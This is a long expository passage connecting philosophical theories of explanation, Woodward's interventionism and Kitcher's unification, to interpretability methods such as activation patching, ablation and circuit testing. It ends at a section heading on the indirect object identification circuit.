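# Standards of explanation for neural network behaviour: difference-making and unification

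## Two accounts of what makes something an explanation

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running the network on many examples and adjusting them slightly as it goes, so that the output moves closer to the desired one. Because engineers don't choose the weights by hand, they can print every one without knowing why the network gives the answers it does. Interpretability research tries to find out why, and researchers in the field regularly report that they have explained some behaviour.

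To judge such an announcement, we need some idea of what an explanation is. A description can be true without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which may describe a species with perfect accuracy but not explain how the bird develops or why it behaves as it does. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what an explanation needs besides truth. Two of their answers correspond to the two ways interpretability researchers now judge results.

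### One name, two explanations

A language model is a network that has learned to continue text. When one is given the words "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", it continues with "Anna". Why does it produce that name?

The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers, each of which performs calculations on the output of the layer before it. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Most layers contain several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, for example from the position of "Anna" to the position where the next word is due. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next.

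Suppose one researcher answers that the model prefers "Anna" because a handful of attention heads carry the name forward. When she disables them, the model no longer prefers it. A colleague answers that the model prefers "Anna" because models trained on text learn a general copying pattern. When two names have appeared and one of them has been repeated, such models continue with the other. He has tried thousands of sentences, and the pattern holds.

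A difference-making explanation and a unifying explanation of the same behaviour could both be right, but the evidence for them has almost nothing in common. The first identifies parts of a single model, and researchers test it by intervening on those parts. The second doesn't identify any parts, and researchers judge it by how much else it explains.

Comparing the two accounts requires first fixing the question, because "Why Anna?" could mean several things. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), Kitcher adopts the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's idea that "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than these alternatives?" He illustrates this with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks are where the money is. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than some other target, but the priest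 wanted to know why he robbed at all.

The model's case divides into different questions in the same way. "Why 'Anna' rather than 'Tom'?" is about how the model tells the two people apart. "Why 'Anna' rather than 'the'?" is about why it produces a name at all, and different heads might matter for it. So the explanandum, the fact to be explained, has to include the contrast. In a language model, the difference between the two tokens' logits measures this contrast. The probability of "Anna" divided by the probability of "Tom" equals *e* raised to that difference, so a difference of 3 makes "Anna" about twenty times as likely as "Tom". A researcher who reports an effect on this difference, rather than just that "performance dropped", makes clear which question she is answering.

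### Explaining by what makes a difference

The researcher who points at attention heads is relying, knowingly or not, on an account the philosopher James Woodward developed in *Making Things Happen* (2003). According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the title captures the view, since for Woodward causation and explanation are about the possibility of intervening and manipulating. Roughly, X explains Y if some intervention on X would change Y and the explanation lets us say how Y would have turned out had X been different.

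The difference-making account depends on the notion of an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes an intervention as an unconfounded experimental change to X that alters Y, if at all, only through X. Randomised experiments are the standard example. Hitchcock and Woodward stress that an intervention is an ideal that controlled experiments approximate. In a neural network the approximation can be very good, because an experimenter can intervene on one component (a neuron, an attention head or a layer) while the rest of the network computes as usual.

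On this account, a causal explanation of why a variable E has the value *e* needs a true generalisation, E = f(C), that still holds when somebody intervenes on C, and a statement of the actual value, C = *c*, from which E = *e* follows. The generalisation must also show how E would change if C took other values. The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. At distance *r* its strength is λ/(2πε₀*r*), where λ is the charge per unit of length and ε₀ is a physical constant. This formula follows from Coulomb's law together with the wire's shape and charge. The same law also gives the field that the wire would have had if someone had twisted it into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. Painting the wire another colour would not change the field, so colour has no place in the explanation.

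Some generalisations hold under more interference than others. Hooke's law, which says that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, holds for moderate stretching but not for a spring that has snapped. A claim about attention heads can be limited in the same way, if the heads determine the name in one form of sentence and have no effect in another. This limit doesn't make the claim false, but anyone who uses it needs to know where it holds.

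On this account, a falling barometer does not explain a coming storm, even though it is an excellent sign of one, because a drop in air pressure produces both. Suppose that pressure drops on 20 days in 100, that the barometer never errs, and that storms occur on 60% of days when pressure drops and 5% of other days. Storms are then twelve times as frequent on days when the needle falls. But if someone holds the needle down every morning, storms still occur on 16% of days (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05), the same as if they held it up.

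Further observation without intervention will not always reveal whether a barometer reading causes a storm. If pressure causes both the reading and the storm, then the two are statistically independent once we know the pressure. The same independence would hold if the reading somehow caused the pressure, which in turn caused the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this pair of structures to show that statistical relations leave causal ones badly underdetermined. To tell the two structures apart, we would have to move the barometer's needle ourselves and see whether the storm follows. Similarly, a set of activations in a network may track the right name on every sentence anyone tries, even though nothing later in the network uses them.

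The word "counterfactual" has several senses. Philosophers of explanation usually mean a statement of what would have happened under some intervention, and Woodward's what-if questions are about counterfactuals in this sense. Work on automated decisions uses "counterfactual explanation" more narrowly, for the smallest change to the input that would have flipped the output. For example, a bank's model refuses a loan, and the applicant learns that she would have got it with 4,000 more in yearly income. This describes a dependence, but it covers only a single decision and a single nearby alternative, and it doesn't describe what happened between input and output. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose interventionist theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses alongside Woodward's, reserves the word for a still stricter sense, the top rung of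 what he calls the ladder of causation. When an interpretability paper presents evidence as "counterfactual", it is worth checking which sense applies.

### Explaining by unifying

The colleague with the copying pattern has shown that a thousand facts about a thousand sentences are, in a sense, one fact. This does not obviously count as explanation under Woodward's test, but some philosophers think that explaining consists in unifying facts in this way. Newton did so on a larger scale when he brought falling bodies and orbiting planets under the same laws.

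Michael Friedman gave the unification account an influential form in 1974. He argued that we understand the world better when there are fewer brute facts, which we must accept without any further reason. His way of counting facts had technical problems, and Kitcher took a different approach in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), which he developed at length in his 1989 essay. Kitcher cares less about how many premises we start from than about how often we can reuse the same reasoning.

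Kitcher's unit is the argument pattern, which has three parts. The first is a sequence of sentences with some words replaced by blanks, the second is a set of instructions for filling the blanks, and the third is a classification that says which sentences are premises, which are conclusions, and what rules connect them. Kitcher illustrates this with Mendel's genetics. The premises are that a gene has two variants, A (dominant) and a (recessive); that organisms with AA or Aa have trait P and organisms with aa have trait P′; that the parents have specified combinations of variants; and that each parent passes on either of its two variants with probability ½. From these one derives the combinations to expect in the offspring, and from those the traits. If the blanks are filled with round and wrinkled peas and two Aa parents, the expected offspring are a quarter AA, half Aa and a quarter aa,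 which gives three round peas to one wrinkled. The same reasoning works for other traits inherited in the same way.

A body of explanations is then better the more conclusions it yields, the fewer patterns it uses, and the more stringent those patterns are. A pattern is more stringent the more tightly its logical form and the rules for filling its blanks limit what can count as an instance of it. The account would fail without the stringency requirement. The pattern "take any accepted statement; conclude that same statement" yields every accepted statement from a single pattern, yet it explains nothing. It is disqualified because it places almost no limit on its instances.

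Kitcher does not say how to weigh these virtues against each other, and he allows that for some bodies of belief there may be no fact about which systematisation is best. He also holds that an explanation cannot be assessed alone, because a derivation counts as an explanation by belonging to the set of derivations that best unifies everything we accept, which he calls the explanatory store. A related rule forbids applying patterns selectively, so someone who uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars may not refuse it for Venus.

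This makes the colleague's claim about the language model easier to judge. "Models continue with the name that has come up only once" is fairly stringent, because it can be used to predict which name will follow in each new sentence, and those predictions could easily be wrong. "Models learn whatever helps them to predict text" covers much more behaviour, but mostly because hardly any behaviour would count against it. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks contain patterns that are both broad and stringent.

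### The flagpole and its shadow

A flagpole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* = *h*/tan θ on level ground when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. At 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole has a ten-metre shadow. Deriving the shadow's length from the pole's height seems to explain why the shadow is that long. The same equation also gives the height from the shadow, as *h* = *s* tan θ, but nobody thinks the pole is ten metres high because its shadow is ten metres long.

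The example was first a problem for Carl Hempel's theory, on which explaining a fact means deriving it from laws of nature and particular conditions. Both derivations meet Hempel's requirements. Kitcher's account of unification also relies on derivations, so it faces the same problem.

On the difference-making account, the pole's height explains the shadow's length, but not the reverse. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, whereas shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end doesn't change the pole's height.

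Kitcher cannot say this, because he wants to derive causal claims from explanatory ones and not the reverse. He instead compares how many patterns of derivation we use with how many conclusions they give us. We already have a very general pattern that derives an object's size from how it originated and what has happened to it since. This pattern covers flagpoles (somebody designed the pole at that height, and it has not changed much), as well as mountains, stars and organisms. If we add a pattern that derives sizes from shadows, we have one more pattern and no new conclusions. If we replace the general pattern with the shadow pattern, we can no longer derive the sizes of unlit objects. Either change makes the explanatory store worse, so the shadow derivation does not belong in it.

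Kitcher himself raises the obvious objection that an unlit tower still has a disposition to cast a shadow of a certain length if lit, so we could perhaps derive every size from such dispositions. Different objects would need different dispositions, such as casting a shadow when lit, casting one after a coat of paint (for clear glass), or casting one after being cut out and unrolled (for the lining of an embryo's gut). Kitcher replies that these are unrelated properties under a single label. A genuine pattern may use only predicates that mark real similarities, and by that rule the shadow pattern is many patterns. This reply is decent, but it depends on a prior judgement about which similarities are real, and Kitcher concedes that the language we already share sets the standard.

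In *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (1992), Barnes argues that the flaw is fatal, because unification by its nature cannot account for the direction of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with the solar system. Newton's laws let us derive the planets' future positions from their present positions, velocities and masses, and we can derive the present positions from the same information about the future. The backward derivations are as numerous as the forward ones and use the same laws and the same kind of premises, so Kitcher's criteria cannot favour either direction. Yet we take the present state to explain the future one. A defender of unification could accept that neither direction is privileged at the level of fundamental physics. But Kitcher promised to recover our ordinary judgements about cause and effect, and his account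 does not recover them in this case.

Barnes seems to have the stronger argument. If so, unification needs another source for the direction of explanation. The source of direction is itself disputed. Woodward's *Flagpoles anyone?* examines machine-learning methods that infer causal direction from observed data using assumptions about independence and invariance. Elliott and Lange (2022), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, read him as also claiming that causal direction in the world depends on relations of statistical independence, and they dispute that claim.

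This problem is less serious for someone studying a network than for an astronomer. A researcher can often work out from a late layer's activations what an early layer computed, which is an inference from effect to cause, like deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow. But within a single run, the wiring shows which way causation goes, because early layers feed late ones and changing a late layer leaves the early ones unchanged. Claims about training are harder to settle. If a model's copying behaviour goes together with some feature of its training text, the wiring doesn't show which feature produced the behaviour, and only retraining on altered text would intervene on the cause.

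### True dependencies that bring no understanding

The difference-making account also has a weakness, close to where unification is strong. A list of factors that all make a difference can still leave the reader with no better understanding.

Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, builds a case on an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that gets a candidate a job. While teaching there, the candidate meets a partner, and in time has children and grandchildren. Telling a stranger only that Lewis's letter caused the grandchildren to exist would be true, and it would answer a what-if question, since without the letter there would be no grandchildren. But the stranger would be baffled. Mentioning the job, the partner and the children would remove the bafflement. Mentioning instead that the dissertation had impressed Lewis,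 that the letter went by post, and that an admirer of Lewis sat on the hiring committee would not. These are real difference-makers too, since the grandchildren would not exist if the letter had been stolen in the post, but they leave the stranger as baffled as before.

This is awkward for philosophers such as Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that people understand something to the extent that they can correctly answer what-if questions about it. Woodward attributes the problem to the unstable link between the letter and the grandchildren, which even the slightest change in circumstances would have broken. Siegel replies that every version of the story describes the same chain of events, and so the same instability, but only one version makes sense. He keeps Woodward's account of explanation but gives up the claim that having an explanation is enough for understanding.

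His tally is open to challenge, because he says that the helpful and the unhelpful additions answer equally many what-if questions but gives no method for counting them. His example is also a single history, in which there is nothing to generalise over. The complaint still applies to networks. A table could correctly list the effect of each of forty attention heads on the lead of "Anna" over "Tom", and a reader might still have no idea how the model picks the name.

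Shaffer (2020) objects that nobody has shown that unification yields understanding either. The forty heads might make more sense to most people if they fell into three or four kinds, each with its own function, but this would have to be tested on readers.

### Why a complete trace of the arithmetic satisfies nobody

Anyone with a trained network's weights can reproduce every step from input to output. Stanford AI Lab researchers call the situation something of a paradox, because deep learning models are closed, deterministic systems whose causal relations we know completely, yet explaining their predictions is among the hardest problems in the field. One can walk through the operations at any level of detail, as teachers do in classrooms, but the researchers write that this doesn't answer the questions that made people want an explanation, such as whether the model treats all groups fairly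 or is safe to deploy.

A model with a billion weights performs roughly two billion multiplications and additions for each token. For the sentence about Anna, the trace would list all of them, ending with the output "Anna". It would not distinguish the steps that favoured "Anna" over "Tom" from those that would have run in much the same way for either name, so it would not show why the model produced one name rather than the other.

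A complete record of one run also leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas that expands into a larger container and settles at a new pressure. An account that followed each of the 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole of the gas would still omit the fact that an enormous number of other trajectories would have led to the same final pressure. Describing the gas by its temperature and volume conveys that fact, which is much of what we wanted to know. Similarly, a great many other activation values would have produced "Anna", and a record of one run cannot show which variations matter.

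Kitcher has simpler examples. In one, someone wraps a telephone cord around a pair of scissors, and the victim of the trick struggles for an hour to free them. The victim struggles because the topology of the tangle lets the scissors come free only if one begins with a certain twist, and a film of every hand movement would not explain this. In another, 1.04 boys are born for each girl in a city over a century. The ratio arises because natural selection pushes towards equal numbers at reproductive age, and more boys than girls die before reaching it. The vast causal history of individual matings and pregnancies does not help explain the ratio.

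On Woodward's account, it is hard to say what is wrong with the trace. Each step makes a difference to some later number, and someone who has the weights can answer any what-if question by rerunning the arithmetic. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) makes the point more generally, arguing that the early interventionist account lets explanations in terms of psychology or biology count as genuine but appears to give no reason to think they are ever better than explanations in terms of physics. Later writers have added measures of explanatory depth, and Michael Strevens would remove from a causal story everything that isn't needed to produce the outcome.

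Kitcher's criterion also doesn't count against the trace as firmly as one would like. "Multiply this input by these weights, in this order" is a single, extremely stringent pattern that yields every output the network will ever produce. The trace's weakness appears only under Friedman's criterion, which counts the facts a reader has to accept without explanation. For the sentence about Anna, the reader has to accept a billion unexplained numbers to explain one name.

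## Testing whether a component makes a difference

Researchers look for the steps that favoured "Anna" over "Tom" by changing one component while the network runs and measuring the effect on the output. Biologists do something similar when they disable a gene or stimulate a small brain region. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, connect both practices to Woodward's account of causal explanation.

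### The procedure

The standard test is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. A researcher first chooses a behaviour and a contrasting input. To find out why the model continues "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna" rather than "Tom", for example, she can change the second "Tom" to "Anna", so that the natural continuation becomes "Tom". Researchers call the original the clean input and the altered version the corrupted input, though both are normal sentences.

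Next she chooses a metric, here the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom". She runs the model on both inputs and stores the activations. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean input and −2 on the corrupted one. She then runs the model on the corrupted input again, but overwrites one attention head's activation with the one stored from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual from the altered value. Suppose the logit difference is now 1.

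To compare components, researchers often express the result as a share of the gap between the two original runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, do:

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 60%

She can then repeat the test for every other head. The shares need not add up to 100%, because a late head may only pass on what an early head supplied, in which case patching either one restores the same part of the gap.

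The contrasting input determines which components the test can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian version locates components that deal with the language. In the example about Anna, both sentences should be completed with a name. A head that makes the model produce some name rather than "the" does the same thing on both, so swapping its activations has no effect, even if the head is important. A null result means only that the component does not contribute to the contrast being tested.

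Some early studies corrupted the input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16, while word replacement produced a much weaker one. Across different versions of the test, the peaks with noise were two to five times as high. The two methods also singled out different attention heads on a name-prediction task in a smaller GPT-2 model. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words because they suspect, and offer tentative evidence, that noise puts the network into states where some of its parts stop working normally.

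A component's measured effect also depends on the metric. Components add to logits, but the same addition to a logit changes a probability by different amounts depending on the starting logit difference. If only the two names were possible, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 would raise the probability of "Anna" from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 5 to 7 would add less than one percentage point. Counting correct answers is cruder still, because a component that raised the difference from −2 to −0.1 would not change the count.

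Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference has its own flaw. A patch that merely damages the model, so that it no longer prefers either name, would move the difference from −2 to 0 and appear to restore 40% of the gap. They advise checking each name's logit separately, to see whether "Anna" has risen or "Tom" has only fallen.

### Choosing the replacement value

Ablation, an older and simpler intervention, removes a component's contribution. In the 1980s, researchers ablated units of small networks at random and found that performance declined gradually instead of collapsing. Researchers today more often ablate a component they suspect plays a particular role, and they have to decide what to put in its place.

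Suppose a head outputs a single number, 9 for some sentences and 11 for others. Setting it to zero changes it far more than switching between sentences does. If the model then fails, the reason may be that later layers need something near 10, rather than that the head was distinguishing the names. Setting the output to its average, 10, removes only the variation, but the head never produces 10. Resample ablation avoids both problems by using the head's actual output on another input, but the result is noisy because it depends on which input the researcher picks.

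Heimersheim and Nanda would rather replace an activation with an average than set it to zero (zero ablation), because zero has no special meaning for an activation. They prefer patching in the activation from a chosen input over either method. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, still recommends zero ablation as a fallback, but only when no contrasting input is available.

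In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) give one formula that covers all these choices. A component's indirect effect is the value of the metric when the component has its natural activation, minus its value when the experimenter has set that activation to something else. The effect size therefore depends on the replacement activation, and they warn that this choice strongly influences which components look important.

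### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers can patch in either direction. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

| Intervention | Input the model runs on | Replacement value | What a large effect suggests |
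|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Clean | Zero | The behaviour needs some output from the component |
| Mean ablation | Clean | Average over many inputs | The behaviour needs an output specific to this input |
| Noising | Clean | Activation on the corrupted input | What differs between the inputs is necessary here |
| Denoising | Corrupted | Activation on the clean input | What differs between the inputs is sufficient here |

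If every component added a fixed amount to the logit difference, denoising and noising would always show effects of the same size. A head that restored 60% of the gap under denoising would remove 60% under noising. If noising the head instead lowers the difference only from 3 to 2, which is 20% of the gap, the most likely reason is that another component can supply much of the same information.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain such disagreements with logic gates. Suppose component C is active only when both A and B are. Noising either one switches C off, so noising finds both. Denoising only A leaves C off, because B is still corrupted. Now suppose C is active when either A or B is. Denoising either one switches C on, but noising only one leaves C on, because the other is still clean. Someone who patches in only one direction will miss either components that work together or components that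 can replace each other.

Sufficiency also means less here than in ordinary speech. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", but the stored activation from the clean input already reflects the head's copying of "Nobel". The neuron could not have produced that activation from the corrupted input. By this test, a network's final-layer output is sufficient for all its behaviour.

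Researchers use path patching to find out which components depend on which. It lets a change in one component reach only one chosen later component. This can distinguish a head that affects the output only through a second head from one that affects the output directly while the second head strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

### What each kind of evidence supports

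Pearl's ladder of causation has three rungs. The lowest, association, concerns which things occur together. The second, intervention, concerns what happens when somebody changes something. The highest, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the ladder to sort claims about neural networks, on the principle that evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

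Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose that a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse. This association supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, that is interventional evidence that the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round the refusal. Finally, researchers might ask which change of activation would have made the model refuse one successful jailbreak. The answer to this counterfactual question applies to that one run, and extending it to other prompts takes further assumptions.

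Tests of association and intervention can give very different results in practice. Joshi and colleagues report that a simple classifier could identify parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy from the activations of BERT, an early language model. When other researchers removed the information that such classifiers relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, so it apparently made little use of that information when predicting words.

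Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual rung, which is hard to reconcile with the usual description of noising as a test of necessity. In their view, patching shows that changing a component is enough to shift the output on average, whereas necessity means that, on a given input, the output would have been different without the component. Averages can hide such differences. If ablating a head raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the ablation changes the logit difference on every prompt.

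For one component and one prompt, however, the counterfactual seems easier to establish than Joshi and colleagues suggest. A network normally computes the same logits whenever it receives the same input, so a researcher can rerun the prompt with the head ablated and see what would have happened. A doctor cannot give a patient a drug and also see how the same patient would have fared without it at that moment. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, accordingly treat a network's own wiring as its causal model. The rerun cannot show whether the result extends to other prompts, whether another component could have done the same job, or whether the head's activation stands for a human concept such as honesty. The warning from Joshi and colleagues applies more strongly to claims like these. They do regard testing in both directions as a practical step towards establishing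 necessity.

They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That count depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" to the rungs. They attribute the problem to the field's unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

### When another component takes over

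Suppose a network's output is the larger of two signals, and both are 4. Ablating either signal alone leaves the output at 4, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. But ablating both reduces the output to 0.

Something similar happens in language models, except that the replacement becomes more active only after the damage. McGrath and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred token, and how much that logit changed when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, 15 for each test. For most prompts and layers, ablation showed a smaller effect than the direct contribution. They had expected a larger one, because ablating a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

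This happened because later layers changed their output in response. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of the heads in layer 20. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and would otherwise have been an obvious explanation.

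The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing the DeepMind study, say that backup components replace about 70% of the ablated component's contribution. Ablating a component that adds 1 to a logit would then make it seem to add only 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar test on individual heads in the billion-weight model Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of its training text. Many heads in the later layers had part of their effect replaced, but ablating them still caused a small, noticeable change. Both studies used models far smaller than today's largest, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to how much any other model compensates.

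Later researchers have treated redundancy as a problem for explanations that involve many components. Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse circuits in terms of AND, OR and "adder" gates. Joshi and colleagues cite backup heads as a reason not to call any one set of components the mechanism for a behaviour.

The remedy depends on when the backup is active. If it only responds to damage, a researcher can hold it at its original activation while she ablates the first component, and the full effect appears. This does not help with the two signals of 4, because the remaining signal is enough to keep the output at 4. There she has to remove both at once, or start from a corrupted run in which both are 0 and restore one, which returns the output to 4. Testing combinations soon requires many runs, since a network with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three.

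### Activations the network never produces

An intervention can push a network outside its normal operating range, like a spring stretched past the limits of Hooke's law. Even if the network normally produces each copied number, it may not normally produce that number in combination with the surrounding ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, investigated how often this happens and when it matters.

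They begin with a geometric argument. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, and natural activations all lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) qualify. But if a researcher patches (0, 1) by copying in the first number of (1, 0), she gets (1, 1), which is unnatural because it lies about 1.41 from (0, 0). They prove that patching enough pairs will produce unnatural points for a natural region of any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

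Grant and colleagues then compared natural activations with activations altered by three methods that researchers use. The first adds the average difference in activations between two kinds of input. The second replaces activations with reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few recurring features. The third is a form of interchange intervention, which swaps a learned part of the activation between inputs. For all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not show that conclusions drawn from these methods are wrong.

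Sometimes the divergence is harmless, because the next layer's weights cancel the unnatural part and the output stays the same. At other times it activates a pathway that no natural input uses. The researchers built a network with three hidden units to show how this happens. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network assigns an input to class A if the units' total output is positive. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class-B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B activation changed the network's answer to A, as someone testing that difference would hope, but it did so through the third unit, which no natural input activates. Adding the same difference to a second class-B activation changed the answer through the first unit, which natural class-A inputs do activate, so the output alone would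 not have revealed the problem.

One safeguard is to move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. In the tiny network, the third unit then stays at zero and the answer no longer changes to A. But this mixture is the midpoint between the two natural class-A activations, and the network does not assign that midpoint to class A. So the network may not handle a mixture of natural activations normally.

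Grant and colleagues also tried adding a penalty while an algorithm learned which part of an activation to swap. The penalty grows as the altered activation moves away from the average of natural activations that should have the same content. In a published experiment on a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing how often the swaps produced the predicted answer. In an artificial task, training on a modified version of the penalty gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual objective. Swaps succeeded more than 99% of the time with either, but those learned with the penalty worked better on classes absent from their training. The researchers acknowledge that they have no general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence. They recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural activations and repeating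 the intervention in different contexts, because a patch that looks safe in one context may change the answer in another.

### Waking a dormant pathway

One form of this problem arises when researchers patch a direction in activation space (a fixed combination of several numbers) instead of a whole component. Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that such a patch can change the output even when the network does not normally use that direction to produce the behaviour.

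Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the right name is "Anna" and −1 when it is "Tom", but later layers ignore it. The second would push the output towards "Anna" if it were positive, but it is 0 on every natural input. The model must therefore be choosing the name somewhere else, and copying either number from an "Anna" sentence into a "Tom" sentence doesn't change the output. But a researcher might instead patch the direction that combines both numbers equally. Replacing the part of the "Tom" activation (−1, 0) that lies along this direction with the corresponding part of the "Anna" activation (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output moves towards "Anna". Because the first number correlates with the name and the second, normally 0, now affects the output, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model stores the name along this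 direction.

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition Makelov's team used. They also argued that the illusions the team reported were artefacts of how it trained and evaluated its interventions.

A good explanation could come under suspicion. Suppose that both numbers naturally change with the name, from (1, 1) for "Anna" to (−1, −1) for "Tom", and that later layers still ignore the first number. Half of the patched direction is idle here too, but the second number does carry the name. Patching the second number alone distinguishes this case from the one where that number is dormant, because the patch changes the output only in this case.

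Grant and colleagues observe that natural activations, by definition, do not vary along a dormant direction, so any movement along it diverges from them. How much this matters depends on the claim. If the direction is dormant, it is still true that patching it changes the name, but it is false that the model normally uses it to choose the name.

### Comparing an intervention with a matched control

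Almost any disturbance of a network may shift its output a little, so researchers often check that their chosen direction has more effect than a random one. In a September 2026 preprint, *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh argues that this check is too easy to pass. The experiments used multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence in which an unnamed expert endorses a wrong option. This sentence made three language models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then had to explain their answers, and the experiments tested whether the computation behind the explanation was still sensitive to which option the expert had endorsed.

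In Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, Eftekharizadeh found directions in the activations that closely tracked which option an expert had endorsed, and erased them. The model's prediction for the next word of its explanation moved by about 0.28% of the distance it would have moved if the expert had endorsed a different option. This effect was tiny but consistently larger than that of erasing a random direction. As a stricter control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels of which option each sentence endorsed and fitted new directions to them by the same method. Erasing these directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect, even though scrambling had removed the information about which option was endorsed.

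The proposed standard therefore requires a control that goes through the same procedure at the same place in the network and lacks only the information the claim is about. The evidence for the claim is the effect that remains after subtracting the control's effect, much as a drug trial subtracts the improvement in patients who took a placebo. Tests of whole components also need such a control. When Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answering run into the explaining run, the measured output moved by 0.194. Copying activations from a run in which the expert endorsed a different option moved it by 0.189. Without this control, the 0.194 would have looked like evidence that the explanation draws on the expert's endorsement.

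The standard also requires researchers to check how large each edit was. Erasing a direction removes only the activation's component along it, so erasing two directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. The model Llama-3.2-1B met the numerical criterion in a test that replaced the information instead of erasing it. But the edits along the tested direction were roughly three times as large as those for the scrambled control and twelve times those for the random control, so their size may explain their greater effect.

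These results come from four fairly small models, and the effects were so weak that a control could easily account for most of them. The scrambled control was also imperfect, because scrambling changed which options the fitting procedure compared. But the argument for a matched control does not depend on the size of these effects, since a fitting procedure can produce effects of its own in any experiment. Eftekharizadeh adds that failing the control leaves a claim unproven but does not refute it, because the network might use the same information through an untested component or direction.

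## Testing whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour

Even a well-controlled test of one attention head does not show how the model gets from "Anna and Tom" to "Anna", because several heads work together. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, a small subset of the network's components and connections that they claim produces the behaviour. To find it, they treat the network as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to a later component.

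Researchers test a circuit by running the model while ablating everything outside the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the procedure for edges. The circuit's edges carry whatever the earlier components compute during the run, while all other edges stay fixed at their values from the corrupted input. If the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom" stays about the same, the circuit can produce the behaviour without any clean information from the rest of the network.

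### The indirect object identification circuit

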